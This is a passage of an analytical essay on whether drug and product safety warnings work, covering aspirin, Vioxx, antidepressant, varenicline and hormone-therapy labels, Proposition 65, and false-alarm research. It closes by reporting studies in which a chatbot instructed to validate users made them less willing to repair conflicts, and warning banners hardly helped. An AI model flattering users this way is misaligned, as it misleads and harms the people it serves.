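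The White House budget office also played a part, though how large is disputed. James Tozzi, then an official there, told a reporter in 1987 that he had informed FDA it had not made its case, and called this procedurally "the best decision I ever made." In a later reply published by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, which he heads, Tozzi pointed out that the health department withdrew the rule itself, ten days after the pediatricians' board asked for delay. The center is not a neutral source, but both accounts can be true.

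The government was right to want better studies, and the pilot helped soften the industry's opposition. But the government should not have delayed the label until the studies were done. Industry representatives claimed that publicity would bias a new study, presumably because parents who had heard about the risk of aspirin would remember giving it. The Institute of Medicine suspected that releasing the pilot results would do no more damage than the publicity already had.

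### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

In 1999, the FDA approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and that was meant to damage the stomach less than older drugs. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, which assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older painkiller. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and intestinal injuries. But 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*. In a trial of that size, this means about 20 heart attacks compared with four.

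FDA received the results of the VIGOR trial in June 2000. The investigators suggested that rofecoxib was harmless to the heart and that naproxen protected it, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But for this to be true, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin is known to prevent.

The rofecoxib label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. In September 2004 a trial called APPROVe found that, after 18 months of treatment, patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

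Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, put the excess in the APPROVe trial at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Applied to the more than 80 million people who took rofecoxib, that rate would mean about 1.3 million additional events worldwide. This figure is almost certainly much too high, because it assumes that everyone took the drug for as long as the trial's patients did. In the British records the same researchers studied, about half the comparison patients then on rofecoxib had taken it continuously for three months or less. The figure also covers the drug's five years on the market, but a late warning can account only for harm in the 22 months before the new label, and only among patients whom a warning would have moved to another drug.

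This case didn't call for a lower standard of evidence either. The labeling rule in force in 2000 did not require proof of causation, and a fivefold difference in a randomized trial is stronger evidence than FDA had for many other warnings. Merck had given FDA the trial, so regulators had the key data, though doctors had to wait until November 2000 for journals to publish the studies behind the drug's approval. FDA's weak legal power may have contributed to the delay, since until 2007 it had to negotiate new warnings with manufacturers.

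The main gap was in analysis, because nobody quickly tested whether naproxen explained the result. Moslemzadeh and colleagues show how researchers might have done so, using British primary care records to compare patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. They did not compare rofecoxib with naproxen, so any protection from naproxen could not have produced their result. This method showed an increased risk within two years of the drug's launch, by about May 2001. A more conventional case-control analysis needed three years, so it would have shown the risk no sooner than the actual label did. The quicker method probably exaggerated the early risk, because prescriptions of a new drug are rising and patients are therefore more likely to be taking it in a later month even if it does no harm.

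### The hindsight objection

Studies of late warnings look only at signals that turned out to be real. Many other signals fade when researchers collect more data, and regulators' sound decisions not to warn about them get little study. Suppose 20 drugs each produced a signal as weak as the one from the seven patients in the 1980 aspirin study, and only two of the drugs were harmful. A regulator who warned every time would have issued two early warnings and 18 mistaken ones. False alarms were a familiar complaint in the 1980s. Soumerai and colleagues, who credit press coverage with helping to reduce Reye's syndrome, open by acknowledging critics who said that faulty studies of common products were causing an "epidemic of apprehension."

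The objection applies fully to the rofecoxib reanalysis. Its researchers chose a drug they already knew to be dangerous, and they do not report how often their method would raise a false alarm about a safe one. They cite an estimate that about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that trials missed. At that rate, even a fairly accurate method could produce more false alarms than true ones.

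The objection from hindsight is weaker for the aspirin label. By June 1982, before anyone knew the outcome, FDA had several studies that agreed, its own reanalysis and the judgment of two expert panels. A regulator could have refused to act on the first study and still have required the label four years sooner.

Some researchers doubt that even the link between aspirin and Reye syndrome was real. *Aspirin and Reye Syndrome*, a 2007 review, argues that the evidence does not establish that aspirin caused the disease, and that the disease may have faded because doctors learned to recognize inherited disorders that resemble it, or because a virus changed. Better diagnosis probably explains some of the decline. But *New epidemiologic evidence confirming that bias does not explain the aspirin/Reye's syndrome* (1989) examined five possible sources of bias and concluded that they did not account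 for the link. Belay and colleagues also note that cases in the British Isles fell after a warning there in June 1986, several years after the American decline began. A change in a virus could explain both declines only if it happened to follow the warnings in each country.

How much hindsight matters also depends on how much harm a mistaken warning would have done. The industry-funded pediatricians predicted panic, delayed diagnoses and overdoses of other medicines, but for most feverish children acetaminophen was an equally cheap substitute. Rofecoxib was a harder case. If the difference in heart attacks had come from naproxen protecting the heart, a warning in 2000 would have sent some arthritis patients back to drugs that caused about twice as many serious stomach injuries, with no benefit to their hearts.

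## Have drug warnings themselves done harm?

Parents who gave up aspirin lost little, because acetaminophen lowers a fever about as well. A warning can do more damage when the people who heed it have no equally good alternative or stop seeking care. Critics argue that this happened after 2003, when the FDA began to warn that antidepressants could make young people suicidal. The risk was real, but young people then received less care for depression, including care that carried no such risk. Researchers still dispute whether more of them died as a result.

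### The risk to young patients

In the late 1990s doctors began prescribing many more antidepressants to children, especially selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class that includes Prozac and Zoloft. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that companies had left much of the trial evidence unpublished. In May 2003 Britain's drug regulator said that nobody under 18 should take paroxetine, an SSRI, and the FDA issued an advisory on the drug days later. In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidality, meaning suicidal thinking or behavior, in young people.

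Companies had recorded suicidal thoughts and behavior inconsistently. In one paroxetine trial, the investigators had put most of these events under "emotional lability." So FDA asked suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify the reports under a single scheme, without knowing which patients had taken the drug. FDA staff then pooled 24 short trials of nine drugs, with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. In these trials, 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo (Dawson and Pies 2026, *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*). That is one additional case for every 50 patients treated for one to four months, the figure the American Academy of Family Physicians gave doctors in its *Practice Guideline Briefs*. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

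FDA ordered a boxed warning in October 2004, and it took effect in early 2005. The warning, printed in Psychiatric News' *Text of Black-Box Warning*, names the harm and describes the evidence. It tells doctors to watch patients starting treatment closely and to ask families to do the same. By the standards of FDA's own guidance, the warning was well written.

Two years later FDA extended the antidepressant warning to young adults. Its advisers had reviewed 295 trials with 77,000 adults, and Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported five additional cases of suicidality per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24, twice the placebo rate. The full analysis covered 372 trials and 99,231 adults. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*, by three former FDA scientists (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026), reports that the odds of a suicide attempt among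 adults under 25 were 2.3 times higher on the drugs than on placebo. The effect was neutral between 25 and 64 and protective from 65. A flaw in how doctors recorded events would be unlikely to produce such a steady change with age.

Khan, Arara and Prasad (2026), in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, call the evidence mixed and say it was not statistically significant. The claim about significance is wrong for the pooled pediatric result, which showed a risk 1.95 times as high on the drugs, with a confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98. Khan later argued more narrowly that chance could explain the result for several of the individual drugs, and that nobody taking Wellbutrin in the trials had suicidal thoughts. But each drug had only a few trials, and researchers pool trials because small ones can't detect a difference between 2% and 4%. Khan has a better case on Wellbutrin, which carries the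 warning because FDA thought the data too limited to exempt any drug.

By contrast, a 2012 reanalysis by Gibbons and colleagues found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior among adults in trials of two antidepressants, and only a statistically insignificant one among children, according to Dawson and Pies. But the reanalysis relied on an item from a general depression rating scale. Spielmans and colleagues note that paroxetine's manufacturer counted suicidal events in 3.4% of its young patients on the drug and 0.9% of those on placebo, while the rating scale items showed no difference.

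Spielmans and colleagues also point to a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents. Suicidal events occurred in 10 of the 109 patients assigned to fluoxetine (Prozac) alone, 3 of the 112 assigned to placebo, and 5 of the 107 who received fluoxetine with psychotherapy. This suggests that therapy might reduce the risk, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

The evidence of a hazard was sound, but the hazard was mostly suicidal thinking, which Dawson and Pies stress is a poor predictor of suicide. Most of the trials also excluded patients who were already suicidal, so they could not show whether antidepressants increase or reduce deaths among the sickest young people, who have the most to lose from a warning that keeps them from treatment.

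### What happened after the warnings

Stone and colleagues explain why the FDA wanted the warning to be prominent. A patient who becomes suicidal soon after starting an antidepressant may be reacting to the drug, but a doctor may assume the depression is getting worse and raise the dose. A doctor who knows about the reaction and sees the patient often can avoid that mistake.

There is little sign that doctors saw patients more often after the FDA's pediatric antidepressant warnings. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 that met its criteria for reducing bias. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring, and it found no increase. According to Patient Care Online (2024), fewer than 5% of patients received the monitoring that the FDA advised. One study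 is thin evidence, and the reviewers themselves urged caution on this point, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

Several of the 11 studies found significant declines in doctors' visits for depression, diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use. Members of the same research group wrote in Medical Xpress (2022) that among 11 million young people insured through Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, visits for depression care fell suddenly by 30% to 40% after the warnings began and stayed down. The review found that marked increases in psychotropic drug poisonings and suicide deaths followed these declines. Psychotropic drugs act on the mind, and researchers use poisonings with them as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

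The warnings may also have harmed school performance. *The FDA and ABCs* (Busch, Golberstein and Meara, 2011) compared adolescents with probable depression surveyed just before the warnings with those surveyed just after. The later group had grade point averages 0.14 points lower.

### How a before-and-after series supports a causal claim

FDA warned the whole country at once, so nobody could assign some teenagers to a world without the warning. Most of the research instead uses interrupted time series, which measure departures from the trend before the warning. In the simplest version, the predicted outcome in quarter *t*, such as the share of teenagers who fill an antidepressant prescription, is

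*a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *T*)

where *T* is the quarter in which the warning came, and *D* is 0 before the warning and 1 after it. The first two terms describe the old trend. The number *c* measures any sudden jump at the warning, and *d* measures any change in the slope afterward.

The method supports a causal claim because most rival causes work slowly. Poverty, family breakdown and gradual changes in medical practice already shape the old trend, so they rarely explain a sharp break in it. Another event could cause the break only if it happened at nearly the same time as the warning. A comparison group that the event also affected, but that the warning didn't target, can help rule this out. The causal claim still depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which gets weaker the further researchers extend the trend.

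Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, applied the method to the records of 11 US health plans. They fitted the pre-warning trend to data from 2000 to the autumn of 2003 and left out the next five quarters, when the advisories, the boxed warning and the heaviest news coverage appeared. The table gives their estimates for late 2006 relative to the extended trend, with 95% confidence intervals for the poisonings.

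| Age group | Antidepressant use | Psychotropic drug poisonings | Suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% (4.9% to 38.5%) | No change |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% (26.9% to 40.4%) | No change |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (−6.5% to 16.9%) | No change |

The percentages make the changes look larger than they were. Among adolescents, antidepressant use was 0.7 percentage points below the predicted trend, and there were two more poisonings per 100,000 people. Among all 2.5 million young people in the study, there were about 77 more poisonings. Still, this count includes poisonings from any cause, so it already subtracts any that the warning prevented by keeping young people off the drugs.

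The adults are an imperfect comparison group because antidepressant use also fell among people over 30, whom the warnings did not target. Either the warnings scared them too, or something else was reducing prescriptions at the same time.

### The case against blaming the warning

The first dispute concerns the poisonings. Lu and colleagues cited a validation study in which about 80% of them were suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues found that this figure came from British Columbia, and that the American figure in the same study was 67%. Two of the validation study's researchers joined a letter criticizing how Lu's group had used it. BMJ editor Peter Doshi described this letter and six other critical ones in *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (The BMJ, 2014).

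The measure also misses about 60% of suicide attempts, which by itself wouldn't distort a trend if the missed share stayed constant. But if a third of the poisonings were accidents or drug misuse, an increase in misuse could look like an increase in suicide attempts. When Lu's group counted poisonings by any drug as a check, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9%, and the increase among young adults disappeared. The young adult result is therefore much less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

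Another objection is that population data cannot link outcomes to individuals' treatment. Lu's group knew that fewer teenagers used antidepressants and that more were poisoned, but not whether the teenagers who were poisoned had gone without the drugs. Spielmans and colleagues cite more detailed studies. Kafali and colleagues used a national survey in which parents rated how badly their children were functioning. Antidepressant use fell from about 2.25% of children to 1.75% after the warnings and recovered by 2009, but it did not fall among the children with the most severe problems. Valluri and colleagues followed 40,309 young people newly diagnosed with depression. The share who took antidepressants within six months fell from 42% to 35%, though it did not fall significantly among those with major depressive disorder. The share in psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%.

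That last result seems to contradict the review's finding that psychotherapy declined. This may be partly because Valluri's group studied only young people with a diagnosis, while other researchers found that doctors were diagnosing fewer young people. Those who were still diagnosed may have been treated well while others went undiagnosed. Kafali's survey did not depend on diagnosis, so it gives better reason to doubt that the sickest children lost their medication.

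Suicide deaths are the most disputed outcome. Khan and colleagues attribute 2,365 additional deaths among adolescents and 3,593 among young adults to the warning. They extended the 1990–2002 decline in youth suicide to 2010 and counted the deaths above that trend. But the adolescent suicide rate was 4.2 per 100,000 in 2002 and 4.4 in 2005. Most of the estimated excess among adolescents therefore comes from assuming that a 12-year decline would have continued for eight more years.

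Stone and colleagues reply that youth suicide fell when prescriptions did. They report that between the warning and the end of 2007, the suicide rate fell 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and 30% among girls aged 15 to 19. But they measure from 2004, an unusual year. Their own table shows that the rate among the younger girls rose 75% from 2003 to 2004 and was back to about its 2003 level by 2007. Gibbons and colleagues had earlier cited the same spike as evidence that the 2003 advisories were causing youth suicides. Prescriptions didn't fall until 2005, so a lack of medication can't explain the spike. Suicide counts in this age group are small enough to jump from year to year, so neither side should rely much on them.

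Longer trends count against the idea that the warning explains the later increase in youth suicide. Prescribing to young people had returned to its earlier level by about 2011, and the steep rise in suicide among girls began in 2013 or 2014. From 2016 to 2022, prescriptions for 12- to 17-year-olds rose 43%, according to Stone and colleagues, while suicide rates remained high.

Britain may offer the best test because antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell much more steeply there than in the United States, by 40% to 50% between 2003 and 2005, according to Spielmans and colleagues. Suicide among 12- to 17-year-olds kept falling as it had before, and hospital admissions for self-harm followed their earlier trend, which is evidence against the idea that such a drop in prescriptions causes suicides. These data stop in 2005 and 2006, so they can't rule out a slower effect.

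Other events in 2004 and 2005 may also have reduced antidepressant prescriptions. Drug companies cut their spending on promoting antidepressants by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006, as popular brands lost their patents. Stone and colleagues think this explains why prescriptions declined in every age group up to 54. The BBC had also broadcast two alarming documentaries about paroxetine, and newspapers had covered the FDA advisories heavily. This coverage could have frightened families whatever the label said. If so, the label did less harm than the critics believe, but the FDA's decision to warn still prompted much of the coverage.

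### Replies and recent decisions

Lu and colleagues told The BMJ that studies like theirs are open to different interpretations, but defended their own. Soumerai argued that the results were too consistent, over 14 years of research, to be a coincidence. That consistency is good evidence against chance, but it doesn't rule out overlapping trends, because the studies examined the same country at the same time and a cut in drug marketing would have affected most of them in the same way.

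Khan's reply concedes that it is hard to show that the warning caused suicides. To explain the delay before suicides rose, it suggests that pharmacies took months or years to use up bottles with the old labels. That explanation fits badly with the sudden drop in care that critics of the warning emphasize. The reply also proposes that the FDA remove the boxed warning and see whether outcomes change, which would produce another before-and-after series open to the same objections.

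Khan's group and Soumerai's both want FDA to move the boxed warning to the ordinary warnings section, where doctors would still have the information. Stone and colleagues answer that no published evidence shows a warning has less clinical or legal weight there. If they are right, moving it would do little good but also little harm. Their own case for keeping the box, however, depends on prominence making a difference.

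FDA had not changed the youth warning by the summer of 2026, when the two groups published this exchange. It has recently focused on antidepressants in pregnancy, which an expert panel discussed in July 2025. In May 2026 FDA (2026) wrote that it had not yet decided on a petition for stronger warnings about that use. Politics make FDA less likely to relax the youth warning. Michigan Public's *Psychiatrists say RFK Jr.'s take on SSRIs is an 'oversimplification'* (2026) describes a plan by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to help people stop taking antidepressants. Dawson and Pies note that Kennedy had wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning covers homicidal behavior.

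Britain is making its warnings more prominent. In October 2026 its drug regulator announced a boxed warning for the leaflets in antidepressant packs, pointing patients to the information on suicidal thoughts (MHRA, 2026). It also expects manufacturers to add a patient card. MHRA's safety chief said the aim was "not to discourage use." Discouraging use was not FDA's aim in 2004 either. British researchers can now choose their measures of visits, diagnoses and self-harm before the new leaflets arrive, which American researchers did only in hindsight.

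### Did the antidepressant warning do net harm?

A warning can do more harm than good even when the evidence of a hazard is sound, and the antidepressant warning probably did. The trials were a good reason for doctors to prescribe more carefully or monitor patients more closely, not for the drop in visits and diagnoses that followed. The warning was justified as a way to increase monitoring, but nobody has shown that monitoring increased. There is little evidence of benefit and fairly good evidence that patients lost care.

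The size of the harm is uncertain, and it could be small. Most of the young people who went without medication were less severely ill, and antidepressants help children less than adults. In Lu's figures, about 700 fewer of every 100,000 adolescents were using antidepressants. At the trial rate of one case of suicidality per 50 users, that would mean about 14 fewer cases. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes all 700 would have just started the drug. Most of those 14 cases would have been suicidal thoughts, and against them are two more poisonings that sent a young person to the hospital. Reasonable people could weigh these differently, and neither number includes the months of untreated depression. The claim that the warning caused thousands of deaths goes well beyond the evidence.

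### Varenicline

The warning on varenicline, a drug sold as Chantix to help people quit smoking, shows a different kind of error. After reports that patients had become hostile, depressed or suicidal, FDA required a boxed warning in 2009 for both varenicline and bupropion, an antidepressant also sold to help people quit. Nicotine withdrawal was an obvious alternative explanation for these symptoms, because it makes many people irritable and depressed whether or not they take a drug.

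FDA also required the manufacturers to run a trial large enough to settle the question. The trial, EAGLES, randomly assigned about 8,100 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a history of psychiatric illness. Among those without such a history, 1.3% of the patients on varenicline had a significant psychiatric reaction, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with such a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The results led FDA to remove the box in 2016. Khan and colleagues note that the information in bupropion's box moved to the ordinary warnings section.

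The trial also shows that avoiding varenicline could lower a smoker's chance of quitting. About 22% of those on the drug stayed off cigarettes from the ninth week to the 24th, compared with 16% on the patch and 9% on placebo. For every 1,000 smokers who chose a patch instead because of the warning, about 60 fewer would have quit for that long. If they had tried to quit with no drug at all, about 120 fewer would have. EAGLES could not measure how many smokers the warning put off, so the total harm is unknown.

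Any harm from varenicline's warning came from a mistaken belief about the hazard, so the case does not show that an accurate warning can backfire. It does show the value of ordering a decisive trial along with a warning based on case reports. Without that trial, EAGLES, the boxed warning might have stayed, as it did for droperidol, whose manufacturer couldn't afford the studies. Even with the trial, the correction took seven years.

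### Menopausal hormone therapy

Hormone therapy falls between the other two cases. In the 1990s more than one in four US women took estrogen, alone or with progestin, partly because they believed it prevented heart disease and dementia, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The Women's Health Initiative tested that belief in two randomized trials of hormone pills, with more than 26,000 women in total. The trials linked the pills to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. In the larger trial, the pill combining estrogen and progestin led to about eight more cases of invasive breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women.

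This was strong evidence of a hazard for women like those in the trials, whose average age was 63. But FDA's 2003 boxed warning covered every estrogen drug, including patches and creams that the trials had not tested, and it covered women in their early fifties seeking relief from hot flashes. The evidence was much weaker for the untested products and the younger women.

Prescriptions fell steeply among women of all ages after the first results appeared in 2002, a year before the boxed warning. The warning can't have caused that initial drop, though it may have kept use low afterward. JoAnn Manson, a physician who helped lead the Women's Health Initiative, told the Associated Press of the warning, "It scares everyone away." Some of the women it scared away could have had relief from hot flashes and better sleep at little risk, while others avoided a stroke or breast cancer. Researchers would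 have to count both groups, by age and product, to know whether the warning did net harm, because the fall in total prescriptions doesn't distinguish between them.

In November 2025, FDA began removing boxed warnings from more than 20 hormone-based pills, patches and creams for menopause (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). Products containing only estrogen will keep a warning about cancer of the uterine lining (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*). FDA has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, and 29 companies have submitted changes.

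Critics reasonably objected to the process. FDA convened an expert panel in July 2025 and held a public comment period instead of a formal advisory committee meeting. BioPharma Dive reported that many of the invited experts already agreed with one another, as did many on the panel on antidepressants in pregnancy a few days later. A panel chosen that way is poorly placed to identify which parts of an old warning are still correct.

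Some parts of the boxed warning on menopausal hormones are still justified. Consultant360 reports that the American Society of Clinical Oncology, a cancer doctors' organization, responded to the FDA's change by saying that women who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that act on the whole body. The trial evidence also still applies to women who start hormone pills in their sixties. The FDA could have narrowed the boxed warning to the ages and products that the trials covered. Instead, it dropped the statements on heart disease, breast cancer and dementia altogether, which may have corrected excessive warnings for younger women but left older women with too little warning.

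## Do warnings change what people do and what they trust?

Drug warnings usually reach patients through a doctor, who can explain them and judge whether they matter, but a chatbot's warning goes directly to the user. For the warning to work, the user must notice it, understand it, believe it, judge it personally relevant and act on it. Psychologists treat these steps as a sequence, because a user who fails at one rarely reaches the next.

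Some users drop out at each step between seeing a warning and acting on it, and these losses multiply. Suppose 70% of users notice a banner, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it, 40% of those think it applies to them, and 30% of those act on it. Then about 5% of all users act (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3). Even if every user noticed the banner, only about 7% would act. These numbers are invented, but trials of real warnings show the same kind of drop-off.

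### How much warnings change behavior

Many trials report their results as Cohen's *d*, which allows comparison between outcomes measured on different scales:

*d* = (average with the warning − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and a *d* of 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that the average person who saw the warning scored higher than about 58% of the people who did not. At a *d* of 0.8, the figure is about 79%.

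Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary Drink Warnings*, pooled 23 experiments with more than 16,000 people. The warnings had a fairly large effect on people's emotions (*d* = 0.69) and on how much they thought about the drinks' health effects (0.65). They raised people's estimates of the chance of disease much less (0.15). They also reduced hypothetical choices of the drinks (−0.32) more than real buying or drinking (−0.18). The effect on emotions was almost four times as large as the effect on real buying or drinking, so a trial that measured only emotions would have overstated how well the warnings worked.

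A warning can be worthwhile even if its effect is small. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer et al., 2016) reports a trial that put labels on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Some packs had large pictures of smoking's effects, and others had only text on the side. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had stopped for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group, a difference of about 19 people per 1,000 smokers. The trial measured behavior with real products, but it compared two warnings, so it can't show whether the text was better than no warning.

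### Proposition 65

Smoking warnings can point to enormous risks, but California requires warnings even when the risk may be tiny. Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list of carcinogens and reproductive toxicants. The list has grown to about 900 chemicals.

A chemical can be listed if a state-appointed committee of scientists finds that valid tests clearly show it causes cancer or reproductive harm. The state can also rely on the findings of bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and the International Agency for Research on Cancer, or on a government agency's requirement that a product carry a warning. Animal evidence can be enough. The evidence behind a listing is therefore often respectable, but the dose that triggers a warning is low.

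For a carcinogen, a business must warn unless it can show that a lifetime of exposure at the relevant level would cause no more than one additional cancer in 100,000 people. About 40,000 of every 100,000 Americans already develop cancer at some point in their lives. For a reproductive toxicant, a business must warn if exposure exceeds one-thousandth of the highest dose at which researchers saw no effect.

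The burden of proof lowers the threshold further in practice, because a business may have to pay for laboratory tests and expert analysis to show that an exposure falls below the limit. If it omits a required warning, it faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue and keep part of the money. An unnecessary warning costs about as much as a sticker. Businesses have therefore posted warnings in parking garages, hotels, restaurants, hardware stores and Disneyland.

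Like many boxed warnings on drugs, the standard wording of California's Proposition 65 warnings gives neither the probability of harm nor the dose. *Consumer Warning Labels Aren't Working* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2016) argues that such labels don't distinguish serious risks from trivial ones. There is little direct evidence on whether Californians still change their behavior when they see one. The signs are so common that avoiding every building with one would make it hard to park, which suggests that people have little reason to respond to them.

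Manufacturers do change their products in response to the law. In 2008 Frito-Lay and other companies settled a state lawsuit by agreeing to cut acrylamide, a chemical that forms during frying, in their potato chips. In 2012 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had suppliers change their caramel coloring so that their colas would not need a cancer warning. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley interviewed people at 32 manufacturers and retailers, and roughly three-quarters said the law had led them to reformulate products. Some may have credited the law for changes they made for several reasons, but the settlements are documented.

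Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of nutrition labeling and found that it cut consumers' intake of total fat by about 11%, while manufacturers reduced the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%. Manufacturers readily cut trans fat because substitutes existed and they did not want to list the amount on their packages.

A label can work this way only if companies can avoid it by changing their products. A company that takes a listed chemical out of its product can drop the Proposition 65 warning. But SB 243 requires every operator of a companion chatbot to show the suitability sentence, however safe its product is, so the sentence can work only by influencing the people who read it.

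### Familiar warnings and missing ones

Habituation is the loss of attention to a warning after repeated exposure. People learn, often rightly, to ignore signals that rarely lead to anything. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were justified because the doctor already knew about the drug interaction or had a good reason to accept it. But doctors can also override an important alert because it looks like the others.

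One remedy is to warn less often, and only where the risk is real. But this can lead people to assume that anything without a warning is safe. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking people which news headlines they would consider sharing. With no warnings, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers marked some of the false headlines as false, people were willing to share only 16.1% of the marked ones but 36.2% of the unmarked ones, because they took the missing mark as a sign that someone had checked the headline. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, this side effect disappeared.

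Legislators face the same problem with AI. If a law requires a warning only on companion chatbots, parents may think that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for a lonely child, although people form attachments to those too. Requiring the same warning on every chatbot avoids that false inference, but the warning then can't help parents choose between chatbots.

### Trust after a false alarm

A warning also affects how far people trust whoever issued it. In 2018 a California judge ruled against coffee companies that had not warned customers about acrylamide, which forms when beans roast. The next year the state exempted coffee from the warning requirement because the evidence did not show that drinking it causes cancer. Few researchers have measured how a reversal like this affects public trust, and the best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings.

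*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The researchers could only partly adjust for other differences between the places, but they measured actual deaths, which almost no other study of warnings can do.

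In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect of false alarms in a controlled experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes warned of ice that never came. They made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, because a system that seldom gives false alarms also misses real ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

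This favors stating uncertainty in the warning itself. An agency that calls a risk "potential" and gives a number can revise the number later without seeming to have misled anyone, but it would have to retract the words "known to cause."

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Since 2024, researchers have begun testing the notices that legislators want on AI products. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict, and trusted the chatbot more, than people who used one that did not flatter them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether warning users would help.

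The researchers recruited adults online who had been through a dispute like one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. Each participant discussed their dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The researchers analyzed 2,610 people, randomly assigned to four groups that differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group saw no banner. The second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human," which is close to the identity disclosure that SB 243 requires. The third group's banner stated that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw the strongest warning, which added that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

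The table gives each label's effect as *d*, compared with no label. Where the researchers reported 95% confidence intervals, they appear in brackets.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Smaller than 0.08 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Smaller than 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | Smaller than 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
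| Likelihood of using it again | Smaller than 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The identity label had no detectable effect. The explicit labels slightly reduced trust in the chatbot (*d* = −0.18). At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Users of the labeled chatbots were about as sure that they had been right, and about as unwilling to apologize or make amends, as users of unlabeled ones. Adding the statement about harm did not make the label more effective.

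One reason the researchers suggest is that a label addresses a person's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which none of the labels reduced. Another is that people tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves, so a user can believe the label and still think "but in my case it's right." A bigger banner would not fix this, because the warning fails at the step of personal relevance.

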